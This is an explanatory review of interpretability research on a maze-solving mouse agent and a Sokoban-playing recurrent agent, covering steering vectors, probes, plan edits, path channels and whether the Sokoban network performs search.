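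A second vector strengthens the mouse's tendency to head for the top-right corner. In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner started from Grietzer's observation that this tendency is stronger when the mouse can reach a square close to the extreme corner of the picture. He edited a maze to open a path to that corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding the resulting vector made the mouse more likely to choose the branch towards the corner. In one maze, the mouse went all the way to the top right instead of settling towards the bottom right. Subtracting the vector had little effect, which puzzled Turner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

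Turner also repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the other networks in the series. The vector worked on all those that go out of their way for cheese, though the network trained on a 2×2 region is a doubtful case because it rarely does so. The effect is therefore not limited to one training run, but Turner judged it mainly by looking at maps of the mouse's moves.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the top-right vector raises that priority. A reader of Turner's post offered a different explanation. The vector is computed from two mazes, only one of which has a path to the corner, so adding it may make the network respond as if such a path existed. This would also explain why subtracting the vector has little effect, since most mazes have no such path to remove. Another reader replied that the network probably uses information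 about the path to compute a general attraction to the top right, and that an edit at a later layer might change that attraction directly.

Turner found that a vector taken from a small maze can make the mouse navigate competently to the middle of a larger one. A small maze fills only part of the picture and the rest is padding, so its corner can lie nearer the middle of the picture. This suggests that the vector partly marks a place in the picture, as the cheese vector does, and doesn't only strengthen the mouse's tendency to go to the corner of whatever maze it is in.

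### Directions in the last convolutional layer

All these edits act at the network's midpoint. Mini and colleagues said in their first write-up that they didn't yet understand how the later layers use the cheese-tracking channels. Information spreads only a short distance at each convolution, so at the midpoint, activations far from the cheese can't yet depend on where it is. If the network plans a route to distant cheese, it must do so in the later layers.

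A researcher from outside the team examined the last convolutional layer, just before the part of the network that outputs the action. The researcher compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, so the path to the cheese began with *up* in one and *right* in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. The researcher then rotated the pair to get eight mazes and added up the channel's activations in each. The totals were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the mouse should go up, and no more than 10.4 in the other six. Channel 73 plays the same role for *right*, and others appear to correspond to *down*, *left* or a combination of directions.

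These channels help to explain how the mouse ends up in the wrong place. The researcher looked at decision squares where the total for channel 73 was above 30. In mazes with the cheese in its training region, the mouse preferred to move *right* in 98% of cases, and the cheese was always that way. With the cheese elsewhere, the channel was just as strongly linked to the move, and the mouse again preferred *right* in 98% of cases, but this led to the cheese in only 33% of cases and to the corner in the other 65%.

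To check that the channels cause the moves, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of mazes it reached the cheese only with the edit, and in 3.5% only without it. The mouse draws its moves at random, so some of these differences must be due to chance, but chance alone would not produce such an uneven split.

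The maze agent's channels for *up*, *down*, *left* and *right* appear to represent only the mouse's next move. To represent a plan, each square of the grid would have to hold the direction in which the mouse would later leave it, which is roughly how the path channels in the Sokoban agent work. The researcher looked at where in the grid the high values occurred, and the only pattern was that they were around the mouse. This check was informal, and it covered a layer whose output goes straight to the choice of action. One would expect to find the next move in that layer even if an earlier layer had worked out a whole route.

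The researcher hypothesized that many components each push for some move, a few towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. This is close to the cue reading. But the pushes can't be very simple. Channel 121 distinguishes two mazes that differ by one wall, so some earlier computation has already taken the walls into account.

*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), a more recent study of a cheese-seeking network, finds that nearness to the cheese has its strongest influence in the later layers, particularly the fully connected layer before the critic's output. But nearby cheese should raise the critic's estimate however the network chooses its moves, so strong activity in that layer is weak evidence about how the network navigates.

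### A belief or a motive?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader objected that it might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should first change that belief, and could leave what the agent wants unchanged. On this view, the single-activation edit gives the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location, and the mouse goes to the wrong place because it still wants cheese.

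One reply from the team was that the channels don't all do the same job. Several encode the cheese's location, but each seems to trigger a computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42 has different effects from editing channel 55, which supports this. It would be surprising for the rest of the network to use the channels so differently if they were only copies of one belief.

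The other reply concerned the meaning of "motivation". The team used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese whenever the maze contains any. Under this definition, changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would count as changing the motivation. According to the reply, any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivational, so a single channel can merely mark a location without undermining the team's claim.

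The reader accepted that last point but still saw a practical difference. If an agent can make complicated plans, giving it false beliefs is an unreliable way to control it, because it's hard to predict what it will do with them. Editing whatever plays the role of its values might be more dependable. The team agreed about the limits of editing beliefs and said they were more interested in how motivations form.

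The experiments favour the reader's description of what the edits do. Subtracting the cheese vector mostly resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it has no effect, whereas a stronger desire for cheese should have made the mouse more willing to take a detour to reach it. But the maze agent is poorly suited to settling the general dispute. Only cheese earned it a reward, so it had no reason to represent the cheese's location except to go there. A network that had learned to seek cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others would be more useful. If channel 55 held a belief, the same edit should attract the mouse in the first kind of maze and repel it in the second.

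### The missing tests for a plan

Whether channel 55 holds a belief or part of a motive, it marks a place to go, so changing it edits a destination rather than a route. None of these experiments applied the tests for a plan that were later used on the Sokoban agent. The researchers didn't train probes to predict, from the activations, which way the mouse would leave squares it had yet to reach. Without such a representation, they couldn't edit a later step of a route and see whether the mouse followed the change. They also didn't look for signs that the network compares the consequences of two routes before choosing one. Extra time to think helps the Sokoban agent, but the maze agent can't be given any because its network has no memory.

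A reader of the first write-up suggested an easy way to find where planning might begin, which was to subtract the cheese vector at successive layers. Subtracting it from the input picture erases the cheese, so the method must work there. By the reader's reasoning, it should keep working while the network is only decoding the image and stop working at the layer where the agent starts to plan its moves. In the discussion of Turner's post, a member of the team recalled that the midpoint was the only layer that had given good results, but hadn't checked recently. That is hard to reconcile with the reader's prediction that the subtraction would work in the earliest layers. Even if it did stop working at a clear point, this wouldn't show that planning starts there, because the subtraction could also fail wherever the network starts to combine the cheese with the walls and the mouse's position,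 which a heuristic also needs to do.

A probe would give a more direct answer if it covered the right squares. In a maze without loops, the walls alone determine the path from any square to the top-right corner, so a probe might predict much of the mouse's route even if the network does not represent one. The most useful squares are those just beyond a fork that the mouse has not yet reached. If the network has a plan, a probe trained on the activations there should predict which branch the mouse will take better than a probe trained on the raw picture. Editing those activations should then change the mouse's turn at the fork, though the researchers would have to repeat the edit at every step.

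## What shows that the Sokoban agent makes plans and acts on them?

Because the Sokoban agent has memory, researchers can show it the same board several times and let it keep computing before it moves, which wouldn't work on the maze agent. Guez and colleagues did this by replacing up to the first ten moves in a level with actions that had no effect. Each of these thinking steps adds three ticks in a DRC(3,3). They tested five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the extra steps raised the success rate by about 5%, while a plain LSTM did not improve.

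Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same in their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, though the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain is net, since the agent solved 6.9% of levels only with the six extra steps and 2.2% only without them. On another 24.3% of levels it succeeded either way, but the extra steps changed the number of moves it took, reducing it on 19.0% and increasing it on 5.3%.

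On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, its attempts without that time had usually gone wrong early. Without thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon. On one of these levels, without thinking steps, it moved one box a single square, then began pushing a second and blocked the way for a third. After six thinking steps, it took the second box to its target first, which left room for the others. Because Sokoban mistakes are often permanent, a short delay before the first push can determine whether the agent solves the level.

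### More time could help a heuristic too

Guez and colleagues counted this improvement as one of the signs of planning. But any computation that takes several ticks to finish will benefit from more of them, whether or not it involves a plan. For example, a network might mark the squares from which a box can never reach a target, starting with the corners and spreading the marks along the walls one square at a time. Extra ticks would make the marks more complete, and the agent would avoid more fatal pushes, yet nothing in the network would represent a move the agent was going to make later. Another possible explanation is that the network's memory is blank when a level begins, and it needs a few passes before its activations settle into their usual range.

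The plain LSTM did not improve with extra steps, which shows that they don't help every recurrent network. We can learn little from this about the spreading marks, because a plain LSTM has no grid for them to spread across.

The other behavioural evidence has the same limitation. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Another, trained on just 10,000 levels, did only 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. Neither network can have relied on memorised solutions, but general rules would carry over to new levels as well as a planning procedure would.

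### Walking in circles

Early in a level, the agent sometimes gains extra time to compute by leaving the square where it started and returning to it without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The agent has to move to gain this time because none of its four actions lets it wait.

Pacing reduces the agent's return because each move carries a penalty of 0.1 and training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per move. The median solution to an unfiltered training level takes 30 moves. For a solution of that length, the 10 points for finishing are worth 10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0 at the start of the level, or about 3.8 if the agent first wastes two moves. A two-move cycle therefore lowers the return by a little over 0.4, roughly half of it from penalties. One would expect training to remove the habit unless pacing made the agent noticeably more likely to solve the levels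 where it paces.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent's pacing in cycles gives the network time to improve its plan. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels and found that most began in the first five steps. If the agent paces to gain time, giving it time should make the pacing unnecessary, and six forced thinking steps did eliminate about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, they held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have lasted. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as it had after pacing, for at least 30 steps.

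They then retrained the network with a fifth action, waiting. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the training run. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. If the circling were mere clumsiness, lowering the penalty for waiting would not be expected to reduce it. Some circling remained even when that penalty was low, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the circles may be accidental.

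They also measured how the plan changed, using a probe that reads from the network where each box will go. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score at the start of a cycle was 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes where the agent wasn't pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.37 outside them. So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves quickly while it does. The difference in speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers matched the steps by time and not by the quality of the plan, and a plan that scores 51% has more room to improve than one that scores 68%. The experiments in which thinking steps replaced cycles are better evidence because they don't depend on this comparison.

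The network may not represent any purpose for the pacing, though Taufeeque and colleagues call it "purposeful". A probe they trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. Perhaps no push has a high probability while the plan is incomplete, so the agent walks about until one does. Reward would preserve that tendency if it prevented enough disasters. The decision to pace could then be a heuristic, even if the agent uses the time to plan.

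### Reading the plan

To find out whether there is a plan at all, Bush and colleagues first had to decide what one would look like inside the network. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends only on the squares around it, so they guessed that a plan would be stored square by square. They defined two concepts:

- *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square.
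- *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square.

Box Push Direction and Approach Direction each take one of five values for a given square: *up*, *down*, *left*, *right* or *never*. On Level 1 from the opening section, three moves to the right solve the puzzle. At the start, the square with the box and the square to its right both have Box Push Direction *right*, and all other squares have *never*. The agent will enter three squares, each from the left, so these have Approach Direction *left*. The board alone doesn't determine these values, because they depend on how this particular agent will play.

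They trained separate linear probes for each of the three layers on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They scored the probes by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The F1 for a label is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct and R is the share of true cases it finds. If 90% of squares were *never*, a probe that always answered *never* would be right 90% of the time. Its macro F1 would be only 0.19, because its F1 would be about 0.95 for *never* and zero for the other four labels.

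For both concepts, probes on the agent's activations did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. The researchers then gave the probes a 3×3 patch around each square instead of the square alone. This helped the raw-board probes a great deal, because the neighbouring squares show where the walls are, but it hardly helped the activation probes. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information about each square into the activations at that square. Probes on all three layers scored similarly.

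A linear probe that sees at most nine squares of the board is a weak baseline, because it cannot take a distant wall into account and the network can. Outperforming it shows that the network has computed something relevant to its future moves, but not necessarily a plan. The decoded labels look more convincing when drawn on the board as arrows. They tend to form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and within the first few steps they often amount to a complete solution. Some arrows are wrong, mostly in the agent's own path when it isn't pushing a box, but the network usually corrects them later.

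Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network, using hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For the agent's own movements, they used a slightly different label, the direction in which the agent will *leave* a square, and the probe reached an F1 of 72.3%.

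The decoded plan also improves while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied their probes after each of the resulting 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose for both concepts over the 15 ticks, in all three layers. The board had not changed, so the improvement had to come from further computation. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same rise and found that the routes grew longer too, even between the ticks of a single move. (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how the network's weights extend these routes.)

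This is hard to explain if the network only spreads marks over dangerous squares. A more complete set of marks would help a probe rule out some routes, but if several safe routes remained, it wouldn't show which one the agent would take.

Part of the rise in probe scores may come from the probes rather than the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their training data because the plan was still forming. Their probes may score badly on those steps because they were not trained on them. Bush and colleagues sampled whole episodes, but only after the third tick of each step, so their training data lacked activations from the first two ticks. But their probes' scores kept rising over several full steps, which the missing ticks would not explain.

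### Making the agent take the long way round

A readable plan could still be a by-product that the agent never uses. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a longer one. The agent normally takes the short one, and they tried to make it take the longer one by editing its plan.

In the first set of levels, the boxes and targets are all in one region of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long path. The researchers added the probe's vector for *never* to the activations at every square of the short path. At the first square of the long path, they added the vector for the direction from which the agent would enter it. In the second set, one box can travel to its target by a short or a long route, and they made the equivalent edits with the vectors for box directions. They designed 25 levels for each set, then rotated and reflected them to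 get eight versions of each, for a total of 200 levels per set.

An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a check, the researchers repeated all the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
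| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often. These levels have only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. The results also varied widely from one set of random vectors to the next, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path. The probe's vectors worked far more often and more consistently. For boxes, the evidence is much stronger in the third layer, where random vectors almost never succeeded, than in the first, where they succeeded more than half as often as the probe's vectors.

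The decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the researchers edited only the first square of the long route, but after four steps the network had filled in the rest and the arrows followed that route. This makes it unlikely that the edits only influenced the agent's next move and left it to find its way from there.

The edits to the agent's path relied heavily on closing the short way with *never* vectors. When the researchers left these out and added only the direction, success fell for both the agent's path and the box's route, but much more for the agent's path. They suggest that the network finds paths for the agent largely by avoiding squares marked *never*, and relies less on this when it plans where to push boxes.

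### A test on hard levels

To test the agent without relying on specially built levels, Taufeeque and colleagues took positions from ordinary difficult levels and edited the plan at a single square, such as the one where a box was standing. The edit raised the score for a new direction and set the scores for the other labels to zero. They then checked whether the agent followed the edited plan.

For each position, the researchers tried all three alternatives to the direction the agent would have chosen. The average effect is the share of all these edits that worked. The best-case effect is the share of positions in which at least one of the three edits worked without leaving a box obviously stuck.

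| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The third row shows why probes aren't enough. The network's activations predict fairly well which box will move next, but editing them in this way hardly ever changes which one does.

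Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because they noticed that the agent mostly ignored edits that would ruin the level. It wouldn't push a box against a wall, for instance, if the box had to come away from the wall later to reach its target. But the measure is lenient. If three edits each had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work in 1 − (1 − 0.493)³ = 87% of positions. The best-case figure of 82.5% is therefore about what three tries would produce, and we can't use it to work out how many of the failures were sensible refusals. The average of 49.3% is easier to interpret.

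### Why the two sets of results differ

The average effect for boxes is lower than any of the success rates in the handmade levels, partly because the agent was easier to steer in those levels. Both routes led to a solution, so the agent had little reason to reject the one the researchers preferred. On a hard level, most changes of direction are bad moves, and an agent that checks its plans should reject some of them. The test counts these rejections as failures, so a perfect score would be surprising for a planner.

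The researchers also changed different amounts of the plan. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and left the old plan in place everywhere else. Taufeeque and colleagues think the contradiction between the edited square and its neighbours may have caused some of the failures. They also report that simply adding the probe's vector, which had worked in the handmade levels, was not enough to produce effects on the hard ones. Bush and colleagues counted whole levels solved by the long route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves, so the percentages don't measure the same ability. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

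The results for the agent's own path are harder to reconcile. In the handmade levels, redirecting the agent was easier than redirecting a box and succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, but on hard levels, edits to the agent's directions worked only 7.1% of the time.

The likely explanation is that the network works out the boxes' routes first and fits the agent's path to them. To push a box to the right, the agent has to stand on its left. On Level 2, once the box's detour is settled, the agent has almost no choice about where to go. An edit that points the agent somewhere else conflicts with the box's route, which still requires the original path. Editing the box's route instead means the agent's path has to change with it. Both groups reached this view, and Bush and colleagues inferred it partly because mistakes in decoded plans were much rarer in the boxes' routes than in the agent's path.

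In the handmade levels for the agent's path, all the boxes and targets lie together at the far end of both paths, so the box routes don't determine which way the agent should walk, and the agent's own directions can. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this in a small level with two equally good ways to reach a box that sat beside its target. Without edits, the agent took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. When the researchers edited its directions on the first step, it committed to whichever path they had chosen. In a nearly empty level, they steered the agent for four steps by editing the box's route. As soon as they stopped, the agent worked out a shorter route and followed it. On hard levels too, the agent usually abandoned a poor plan once the edits ended, so the network keeps revising the plan that controls the agent's moves.

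These results satisfy both parts of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan, most clearly for the routes of boxes. Those routes are the most important part of a solution because Sokoban is mainly about getting boxes to targets. But a list of box directions for each square is not a complete solution, because it doesn't give the order in which to move the boxes.

### Does the plan account for the gains from thinking?

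If extra thinking time helps because the plan improves, an agent that has not yet learned to form plans should gain nothing from it. To test this, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each copy, because the labels depend on how the agent plays, which changed during training. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. Probe performance correlated strongly with the number of extra levels solved. The gains were small in copies where the probes decoded the plan poorly, and became reliable only once the probes decoded it well. The network's ability to improve its plan during thinking steps appeared at about the same time.

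Correlations like this are common early in training, when almost everything about a network improves. Later training is more informative. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the gain from thinking appeared within 70 million steps, and on medium levels that gain began to decline slowly after about 200 million. Meanwhile, the agent's ordinary success rate on those levels rose from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at 2 billion, so the gain from thinking doesn't simply follow the agent's general skill. Bush and colleagues' comparison stops at 50 million steps, so it doesn't show whether the plan and the gain remain correlated after that.

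Their most direct evidence comes from another set of handmade levels, in which the obvious first move is fatal. In this example, P is the player, B a box, T a target and # a wall:

```
   ###########
   #   #######
   #   #######
   # PBT   BT#
   #   #######
   #   #######
   ###########
```

One push to the right puts the nearer box on a target but blocks the corridor, so the player can never get behind the farther box. The player must first go round and push the nearer box up or down out of the way.

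Bush and colleagues made 80 levels of this type for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14, or one more step for every four extra squares. Each thinking step passes through nine layers, and each layer can carry information one square farther, so a signal could travel nine squares per step. The agent seems to work along the corridor more slowly than that, at a little over one square per tick. Consistent with this, the decoded plans show a path growing back from the far end, and the plan for the nearer box changes when the path reaches the entrance.

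A heuristic might also pass a warning along the corridor at that speed, so Bush and colleagues tried editing the plan directly instead of giving the agent time to think. They used 200 levels of this design, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. At the entrance to the corridor, they added the vector for the agent stepping in, which the plan would contain there once the path had grown back to the entrance. In other runs they added a vector at the nearer box for pushing it aside, or added both vectors. With these edits, and still without thinking steps, the agent solved levels that it had always failed before.

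The edit that worked better depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's step into the corridor was highly successful, while marking the box's new direction did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, marking the box's direction worked much better than marking the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects the conflict between the agent's path and the planned push in the second layer, or between the second and third, and changes the box's route in the third.

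## How does the Sokoban agent build a plan, and is that search?

Probes can show a path growing across the board tick by tick, but they only read the activations, so they can't explain what makes the path grow. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which Taufeeque and three co-authors presented at ICLR 2026, examines the network's weights for the cause and describes how the activations at one tick produce those at the next. The network is the same DRC(3,3) as in their 2024 paper.

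### Where the plan is stored

The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, 32 in each layer, and found that many are *path channels*. Each path channel for boxes stands for one direction, and a high activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it in that direction. Anyone who knows which channels stand for "box right" can read the planned pushes to the right without training a probe.

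The actual channels are messier. Several channels represent each direction, some mark a planned push with a negative number instead of a positive one, and many are offset from the board by a square or two, so the researchers had to realign them. Other path channels represent the agent's own moves or mix several directions.

To check their labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the moves that the agent later made. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations. When the regression used only the current board, the correlation fell to 0.21, so most of what it could predict about these channels depended on future moves.

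The plan needs more than one arrow per square when a box has to cross the same square twice in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, for about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Until the agent makes the first push, that push's short-term channel blocks the second push from entering the short-term channels. The second push then moves from the long-term channels to the short-term ones. This gives the plan some order in time, though the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

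### How a path grows

The encoder, which processes the picture of the board, starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these segments. The kernels are the small grids of weights that connect path channels to one another and to themselves from one tick to the next.

In a box-right channel, a forward kernel copies activation from each square to the one on its right. A box pushed right from square 4 lands on square 5, and the path can continue from there. A backward kernel copies activation from each square to the one on its left. If pushing right from square 5 leads to the target, then pushing right from square 4 is useful too, because it brings the box to square 5. Other kernels let a path turn, but their weights are much smaller, so a path usually runs straight until something stops it.

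Leaving out the LSTM's gates, the update for the box-right channel r at square x has roughly this form:

rₙ₊₁(x) ≈ rₙ(x) + f · rₙ(x−1) + b · rₙ(x+1) − c · (other directions at x) + (input from the picture)

The weights f and b are for forward and backward extension, and c is how strongly other directions at the same square suppress this one. The picture adds positive values where paths should start and negative values at obstacles such as walls. Each kernel shifts activation by exactly the distance a push moves a box, so the paper describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of what each action does to the board.

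A small corridor shows how these parts work together. T is the target, B the box, P the player and # a wall:

```
   ########
   #T  B P#
   ########
```

Squares 1 to 6 are open, counting from left to right. The target is on 1, the box on 4 and the wall at the right-hand end on 7. The box has to go left, but at first the network starts a path from the box in both directions, and another that leads back from the target.

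The numbers below are illustrative, not taken from the real network. They follow a simplified rule with f, b and c all equal to 0.5. At each tick, a square adds half the value of each neighbour on the same route and subtracts half the value of the rival direction at that square. Values stay between −1 and 1. The left-hand route covers only squares 2 to 4, and the wall's value in the box-right channel stays at −0.8.

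| Tick | Left, square 2 | Left, square 3 | Left, square 4 (box) | Right, square 4 (box) | Right, square 5 | Right, square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

At tick 2, the path from the box and the path from the target meet on square 3. The right-hand path has also grown by one square, and the two directions are still tied on the box's own square. But the wall's negative value has already reached square 6. By tick 4 it has turned square 5 negative, so nothing supports a push to the right, while the completed left-hand route keeps strengthening the push to the left. At tick 5, only the left-hand route remains.

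The network must also turn the box's route into moves for the player. The player has to push from behind, so the agent-left channels copy the box-left activations one square over, onto squares 5, 4 and 3. The agent channels' own extension kernels then connect this path to the player on square 6. Another set of channels picks out the direction marked at the player's position, and the output layer turns it into the next action. After the player moves, the new picture cancels the part of the path just completed. Copying from the box channels would explain why edits to the agent's own directions had so little effect on hard levels.

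### Choosing a route and giving one up

To test the competition between directions, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. The box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at the start, but within a couple of moves the slightly stronger one took over and the other disappeared. When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never settled on one.

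The paper calls this *winner-takes-all* selection. It applies only to the short-term channels, so the network can keep plans for later without them competing with the next push. The weights are also slightly uneven, so "down" reinforces itself more than "right" does, which can decide a tie.

Pruning matters most when a path has taken a wrong turn some way back. In one 20×20 level, the path growing backward from the target reached a junction and went straight up instead of turning, because the weights for going straight are larger. It turned a corner further on and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back along the path and weakened that choice at the junction. The other branch replaced it and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values near that wall to positive ones of the same size, the network kept the bad branch and tried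 to continue it through the wall.

They repeated the edit in 512 levels, wherever a square on a path had lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. If the negative value had caused the loss, making that value positive should prevent it. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The paper suggests that negative values in the short-term channels also take part in the winner-takes-all competition and help to avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. That is plausible, but the evidence for pruning is still much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

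### Testing the account as a whole

If the path channels store the plan, erasing what they have stored should hurt the agent far more than erasing the rest. The researchers cleared the stored state of different groups of channels and measured the fall in the solve rate on medium levels:

| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
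| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison because they involve equal numbers of channels. Clearing path channels did about four times as much damage. The agent still solved some levels with all 59 cleared, which makes sense if it can rebuild part of a plan from the current picture.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing with probes. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, while edits with the box-direction probe had averaged 49.3% in the 2024 paper. The researchers explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so an edit based on it changes activations that don't affect the move. If so, part of the earlier shortfall came from the probe, not from the plan having weak control over behaviour.

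The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and these developed the same kinds of channels. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. This check was coarser than the original analysis because an automated method labeled the channels. On the first network, that method's labels for box and agent channels had matched the hand-assigned labels with an F1 of only 73.7%.

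The inhibition appears early in training. To follow it, the researchers compared the average weight with which a direction reinforces itself with the average weight between different directions:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This value equals +1 when each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. It rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

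### Two readings of the same network

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's method as "parallelized bidirectional search". The plans they decoded from the network grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often on several routes at once. In some levels the network first plans a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one that works. In others it changes which box will go to which target. They saw plans form even on boards unlike any in training, including boards with extra boxes, walls that appeared or disappeared during play, or no player.

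They take the revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans, and they present this evidence as qualitative. The revisions show that the network corrects bad plans, but not that it compares one plan's score with another's, since a bad route could also disappear because something blocked it.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with what they called low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. They had looked for two signs of search and found neither.

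The first was a value attached to each plan. The researchers trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of the return from the network's activations. A probe that used the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. Probes that used one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign in these probes' outputs that different routes had different values. The whole-board probe did almost as well when it received only the average activation of each channel, so it was probably just counting the squares that the agent would step on. More steps mean a lower return, and the count requires only the chosen plan.

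The second sign was that the number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of positions A* examines is one measure of how much searching a level requires. A* keeps a collection of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated the remaining cost by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target.

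That mismatch is weak evidence against search. A* examines positions one at a time, while the DRC updates every square of the board at every tick. If the DRC extends ten paths at once, its running time should depend mainly on the paths' length and how often it has to backtrack, even on a level where A* would examine thousands of positions. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged that the network might search with a different heuristic.

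### Does the mechanism settle it?

They defined search as having rival plans, evaluating each one, and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they had not found rival plans in the network at the same time. The later paper found them in the level with two equal routes, where both routes are present until one suppresses the other. It therefore adds new evidence for the first part of the definition, as well as new vocabulary.

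The other two parts are harder to judge. The paper compares the activations in path channels to a value function. Positive activation starts at targets and negative activation starts at walls. Both spread along paths, and the network selects the direction with the stronger activation. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk about this work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call these activations "sort of a value function" and define search more loosely, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion.

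An experiment with two routes, one of 13 pushes and one of 7, shows that the network doesn't compare their lengths, although every extra step reduces the reward. The researchers wrote most of both routes into the network's starting state, leaving each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with the higher activation. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete and can suppress the alternatives before a longer route is complete.

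Breadth-first search favours short paths for a similar reason. It explores outward from the start one step at a time and returns the first path to arrive. It is a standard search algorithm, even though it never calculates how good a path is. Part of the disagreement over the DRC is therefore about how to define search. The DRC qualifies, at least when finding a route for one box, if search only means trying alternatives and keeping the first one that succeeds. It has trouble meeting a definition that requires an explicit value for each plan, but so does breadth-first search.

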